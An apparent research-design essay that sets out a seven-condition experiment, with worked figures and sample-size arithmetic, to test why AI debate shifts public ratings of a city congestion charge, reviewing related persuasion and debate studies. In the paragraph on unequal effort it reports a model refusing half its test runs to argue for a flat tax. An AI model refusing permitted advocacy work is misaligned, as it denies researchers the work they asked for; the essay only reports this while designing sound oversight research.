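Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering its centre. A researcher can randomly divide people into groups, show each group something different and ask everyone to rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100, even though the decision has no answer key. The three explanations of debate's success predict different gaps between some of the groups' ratings, so one experiment with enough conditions and people could test all three.

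Below, A is the case for the charge and B is the case against it. Each person should take part only once, because people in the quiz experiment who faced the same AI persuader repeatedly learned to discount it.

### Seven conditions

The unaided group reads something unrelated for as long as the other groups read about the charge, and must then get exactly the same question and options as people who have heard a debate. Its average is the baseline for the other comparisons.

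A second group reads a neutral briefing containing every fact the advocates may use. The difference between this group and the unaided one measures the effect of the facts without any advocacy. If the briefing moves average support from 55 to 58 and a debate moves it from 55 to 59, most of the debate's effect came from information that people could have had without it. Hewitt and colleagues made a similar comparison between people who discussed a policy with an impartial AI system and people who chatted about travel.

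One more group hears only an advocate for A, and another hears only an advocate for B. These groups show how far each case moves people when nobody answers it. The researcher has to assign people to the two groups regardless of what they already think. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants, always against the participant's starting view. That design works well for measuring persuasion, but here it would mean that only opponents of the charge heard the advocate for A and only supporters heard the advocate for B. A might then move people further just because the opponents cared less.

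The fifth group reads paired monologues, the same two texts word for word. If their combined effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects, the difference comes from seeing the cases side by side.

In the debate condition, the advocates open with those texts and then reply to each other, so the difference between debate and paired monologues measures the effect of the replies. Earlier results give little idea how large that effect will be. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which used questions with known answers, judges generally did better when two AI advisers interacted than when they saw the advisers' separate answers, but with one pair of models on one question set, the separate answers gave the highest accuracy. In a preliminary test on coding problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second one-sided transcript to consultancy. The second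 transcript made no detectable difference to the larger judge model's verdicts and made the smaller model's worse.

The seventh condition repeats the debate with an error planted in A's case. The error must not make the case less persuasive to people who hear it unopposed.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that if either side has an advantage, it is A.

| Comparison | Persuasion cancels | A has a truth advantage | A has an ease advantage |
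|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral briefing against unaided | Same | More support, if people can see the merits for themselves | Same, unless the facts themselves are appealing |
| A alone and B alone, each against unaided | Equal and opposite movements | A moves people further | A moves people further |
| Paired monologues against unaided | Same | More support | More support |
| Debate against unaided | Same | More support | More support |
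| Debate against the sum of the one-sided effects | Same | Same, or more support if replies expose errors in B | Same, or more support if A also has the easier replies |
| Debate against paired monologues | Same | Same, or more support for the same reason | Same, or more support for the same reason |
| Flawed A alone against sound A alone | Same | Same | Same |
| Debate with flawed A against debate with sound A | Same | Less support | Same |

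The last two columns are almost identical in the rows above the two about the flaw. We can use the first six conditions to detect and measure any net advantage A has, but not to determine whether A has the better case or the more appealing one.

The briefing comes closest to separating the two explanations. If A gains as much from the briefing as from the debate, the advocates' style can't be the reason. But the gain could still come from facts that are appealing rather than important. For example, one photograph of a child with asthma may sway readers more than a table of bus times that affects thousands of commuters. If A gains less from the briefing, the result is just as hard to interpret, because A may have a good argument that people understand only when somebody explains it.

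### A worked example

Suppose that average support is 55 in the unaided group, 69 after the advocate for A and 41 after the advocate for B. The lone advocates move people by +14 and −14, so the additive test predicts that a debate will leave support at

55 + 14 − 14 = 55.

Now suppose that the advocate for B moves people only to 45. The prediction becomes

55 + 14 − 10 = 59.

The same debate result means different things in the two cases:

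| Average after debate | If B alone gives 41 (sum predicts 55) | If B alone gives 45 (sum predicts 59) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The two pushes cancel | The debate removes A's advantage of 4 points |
| 59 | The debate adds 4 points for A | The one-sided effects add up, and the debate adds nothing |
| 64 | The debate adds 9 points for A | The debate adds 5 points for A |

In the right-hand column, the one-sided conditions show that the two cases weren't equally persuasive, so equal pushes can't explain the 55. A researcher who had only the debate and the unaided group would read that number as cancellation. Perhaps B's advocate answered the point that had made A attractive, or people may have taken the equal speaking time as a sign that the question was close.

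If the debate produces 59, A has a net advantage and the replies have no visible effect. If it produces 64, something about the debate helps A, and the paired monologues would help show what. If the monologues also produce 64, reading the two cases together was enough to produce the extra five points. If they produce 59, the extra points came from the replies, but A's advocate may have had either sound objections to B or just better comebacks.

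### The planted flaw

To test for merit, the researcher has to change how good a case is without changing how good it looks. This should be possible, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The two versions can even use identical words. Suppose A's advocate cites a trial in an invented city, where traffic fell by a fifth after it introduced a charge. In the sound version nothing else changed, while in the flawed version a new metro line opened the same month and B's advocate has a document proving it. People who read only A's case see the same text in both versions, so the flaw can't make it less persuasive to them. In the debate, B's advocate can point out that the metro may explain the fall in traffic.

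If the merit of a case matters, the flawed case should do worse only when an opponent is present. If opposing persuasion cancels out, or the more appealing side wins, A's case should do equally well in both debates.

Errors of reasoning are harder to plant because the text itself has to change. The researcher then needs another group that hears the flawed case alone, and subtracts any difference between the versions when heard alone from the difference in debate. With both comparisons, the two versions don't have to be perfectly matched.

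The flawed debate could also lose support because people turn against any case that someone attacks confidently. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* distinguishes two effects of expert testimony about the reliability of eyewitnesses. It can make jurors more sceptical, so that they doubt every eyewitness, or more sensitive, so that they doubt the ones who had a poor view. In a summary by Leippe and Eisenstadt, expert testimony increased scepticism in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Sensitivity increased in only two of the eight studies where it could be checked.

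The experiment therefore needs a further debate in which B's advocate makes a false accusation against the sound case, for instance that a metro line opened when none did. A's advocate knows this is untrue and can produce the city's transport records. The following averages are invented:

| Pattern | Sound case | Flawed case, real error pointed out | Sound case, false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
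| People respond to merit | 59 | 53 | 58 |
| Any accusation works | 59 | 53 | 53 |
| No accusation works | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Only the first pattern supports the view that better-founded arguments win. An experiment without the last column couldn't tell it from the second.

Merit can affect a verdict only if it changes what the advocates can say or show. Without the records, or some other way of checking, the two accusations could produce nearly the same transcript. One advocate would say that a metro line opened, the other would deny it, and people would have to guess.

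Mock-jury research offers some hope that people can notice the difference. In *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed flaws in weak scientific evidence made jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality between two experts, partly by making their deliberation more productive. People who judge a debate alone might therefore miss errors that a group would catch. But in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion barely changed the accuracy of groups of human judges, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over.

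If people punish a planted error in the flaw test, merit can change verdicts on the congestion charge, but A's original four-point advantage may still have come from something else. To find out, the researchers could ask supporters and opponents to list the errors in both original cases, correct the ones they agree on and run the conditions again. If A's advantage shrinks once A's own errors are gone, part of the advantage came from those errors.

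### How many people the experiment needs

The additive test asks how far the debate departs from the sum of the one-sided effects:

departure = debate − A alone − B alone + unaided.

This combines four averages. If ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* and each group has *n* people, each average has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, and the departure has a variance of 4*σ*²/*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true departure of *δ* in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

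*n* = 4*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A standard deviation of 28 is a reasonable guess for a divided public, since answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have one of about 29. For a departure of 5 points,

*n* = 4 × 784 × 7.84 / 25 ≈ 980.

The four groups therefore need about 3,900 people in total. Detecting a 3-point departure would take about 2,700 people in each group. Comparing only debate with unaided judgment takes far fewer people, about 490 in each of two groups to detect a 5-point difference, which may be one reason researchers rarely go beyond that comparison.

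With 980 people per group, the standard error of the departure is still 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. If the debate average exactly matched the sum, that result would rule out large departures but not one of two points. If the true debate average were 55 when the sum predicted 59, the experiment would detect the difference only about 60% of the time.

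Asking people for their views beforehand makes the estimates more precise. If the first and second ratings correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, about 350 people per group would be enough. But people who have just written down a number may stick to it, so it would be better to ask them a week earlier.

Running all seven conditions with 980 people each would take 6,860 people, about as many as the 6,923 listeners Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their four experiments. The false-accusation debate would add another 980. Carro and colleagues planned their study of human judges to detect medium-sized effects, which they calculated would take at least 200 people in total.

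Unlike a study with an answer key, a study that uses several policy questions has nothing to determine which side of each question to call A. If debate favours the supporters of a congestion charge by five points and the opponents of a rent cap by five, and the researcher labels both "for" cases A, the average departure is zero. That would look like cancellation even though persuasion didn't cancel out in either debate. A pilot study can fix this by identifying the more persuasive side of each question. The pilot has to use different people, because a side that looked stronger partly by luck will tend to look weaker the next time, which would make debate seem to have reduced its advantage.

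### What could fake or hide cancellation

If opposing persuasion cancels out, debate and unaided judgment should give the same result, but a careless experiment can easily produce that result for other reasons. It can also produce a difference even when the persuasion does cancel out.

Reading time can distort the comparison because a debate contains two cases. If the researcher shortens both to keep the total equal, each advocate makes fewer claims than it did alone. If this halved both pushes in the second example, the debate would end at 57 instead of 59, closer to the unaided average than it should be. If both cases keep their full length, tired readers may skim the second, which gives the first an advantage and hides cancellation. The best design probably keeps both cases at full length, adds unrelated reading to the one-sided conditions and varies which case comes first.

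The one-sided conditions and the debate must also use the same format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. If the lone advocates could chat with people but the debates were fixed transcripts, A's four-point advantage in the one-sided conditions might shrink to less than three points in the debate because of the format alone, which would look like partial cancellation.

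A debate also makes it obvious that both speakers want to persuade, while a lone advocate can pass for a helpful adviser. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card with a chatbot's instructions and a notice that it intended to persuade. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated two points or more on each. If this purpose were clear only in the debate, both speakers would be less persuasive there and any net advantage for one side would shrink, so all participants should get the same notice.

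Speaking order can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the last speaker gains five points. If A always speaks last, a debate between two equally persuasive cases ends at 60 instead of 55, which hides the cancellation. If B always speaks last, the same five points outweigh A's four-point advantage in the second example, and the debate ends at 54. To account for position, Carro and colleagues presented each of their debates in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped. Researchers running this experiment should do the same and report the results for each order separately.

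People's starting views matter because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) studied 336 people who talked to chatbots with a political stance. In their conversations, moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researcher should therefore recruit equal numbers from both camps, analyse them separately and record the spread of ratings. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread on political proposals grew by 0.11 points on a 10-point scale after conversations with AI, though this wasn't clearly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). In the deliberative polls, the spread shrank by 0.13 points.

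The ends of the scale cause a related problem. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points but can easily fall by 14. For that person, the sum predicts 86 even if the two cases are equally persuasive, so B appears to have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with high agreement, and they think the difference may partly reflect how much room people had to move.

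Prior exposure can make cancellation seem to occur when it hasn't, if participants already know both cases, or make it harder to detect, if they know only one. The researcher could measure this exposure by asking everyone beforehand to write down the best arguments on each side. It would be better to give both cases to a random half of the participants a week earlier and see whether this changes the results.

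Differences in the advocates' skill can create or hide a net advantage for one side. If the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured added up, a debate between an AI system and a random layperson would move support by 9.2 points toward whichever side the AI defended. A strong advocate for the weaker case could also make the two sides look equal. The experiment should therefore include strong and weak advocates on each side in every combination. If opposing persuasion only cancels out, two strong advocates should leave support at the same level as two weak ones.

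Using one model for both sides doesn't guarantee equal effort. In test runs for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, GPT-5.6-terra refused 5 times out of 10 to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes on people with lower incomes. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift toward a shared position, so they required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning. If an advocate half-concedes in debate but argues firmly when alone, the opposing advocate would look better in debate than it really is.

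A follow-up some weeks later would show whether cancellation lasts. Suppose A's case moves people by +14 points and B's by −14 on the day, and a month later people retain half of A's effect but only 30% of B's. Support has then risen by 2.8 points, perhaps because A told a more memorable story. Waiting too long, however, could make a real advantage look like cancellation. If a net advantage of four points faded as much as AI's effect did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 0.6 points would be left, and nearly any debate would look like cancellation. The follow-up should also include the people who heard only one advocate, to show whether any persuasion is left to cancel.

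### What researchers have run so far

No preprint posted by early October 2026 appears to have tested all these conditions together on moral or policy questions, though several studies have tested some of them.

On policy questions, the experiments on competing political frames come closest to this design. Participants heard one side, the other or both, which corresponds to the two lone-advocate conditions and the paired monologues. But the messages were short, and neither side could answer the other. On moral questions, the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues included debates and consultancies for both sides, but its only judge was an AI model, and its results are hard to interpret because the judge's unaided answers are missing.

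*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared debate with a condition it calls sealed monologue, using groups of six AI agents that played citizens discussing policy. For five of the six models tested, the average number of agents who ended up supporting a position didn't clearly differ between the two conditions. But individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, also in five of the six models, so debate had some effect that the averages didn't show. An experiment with human judges could easily make the same check by running one condition twice.

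In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), six people watched AI systems debate 20 topics as Japanese rap battles, including whether Japan should charge for ambulances. People changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases, though they rarely reversed it completely. Since everyone watched a debate on every topic, we can't tell how often they would have changed their stance without one.

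A mock-jury experiment, Mitchell and Garrett's *Battling to a draw* (2021), has a more useful set of comparisons. It tested whether a defence expert can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. According to a summary by the forensic-science research centre CSAFE (*Battling to a Draw*, 2025), the 1,716 mock jurors included a control group that heard no fingerprint evidence and a group that heard the prosecution's expert unopposed. Other jurors heard the prosecution's expert and one of three kinds of rebuttal. All three rebuttals changed how jurors saw the prosecution's evidence, and the most effective was new evidence that excluded the defendant as the source of the print. The effect also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, a difference in values that would matter at least as much in a debate about policy.
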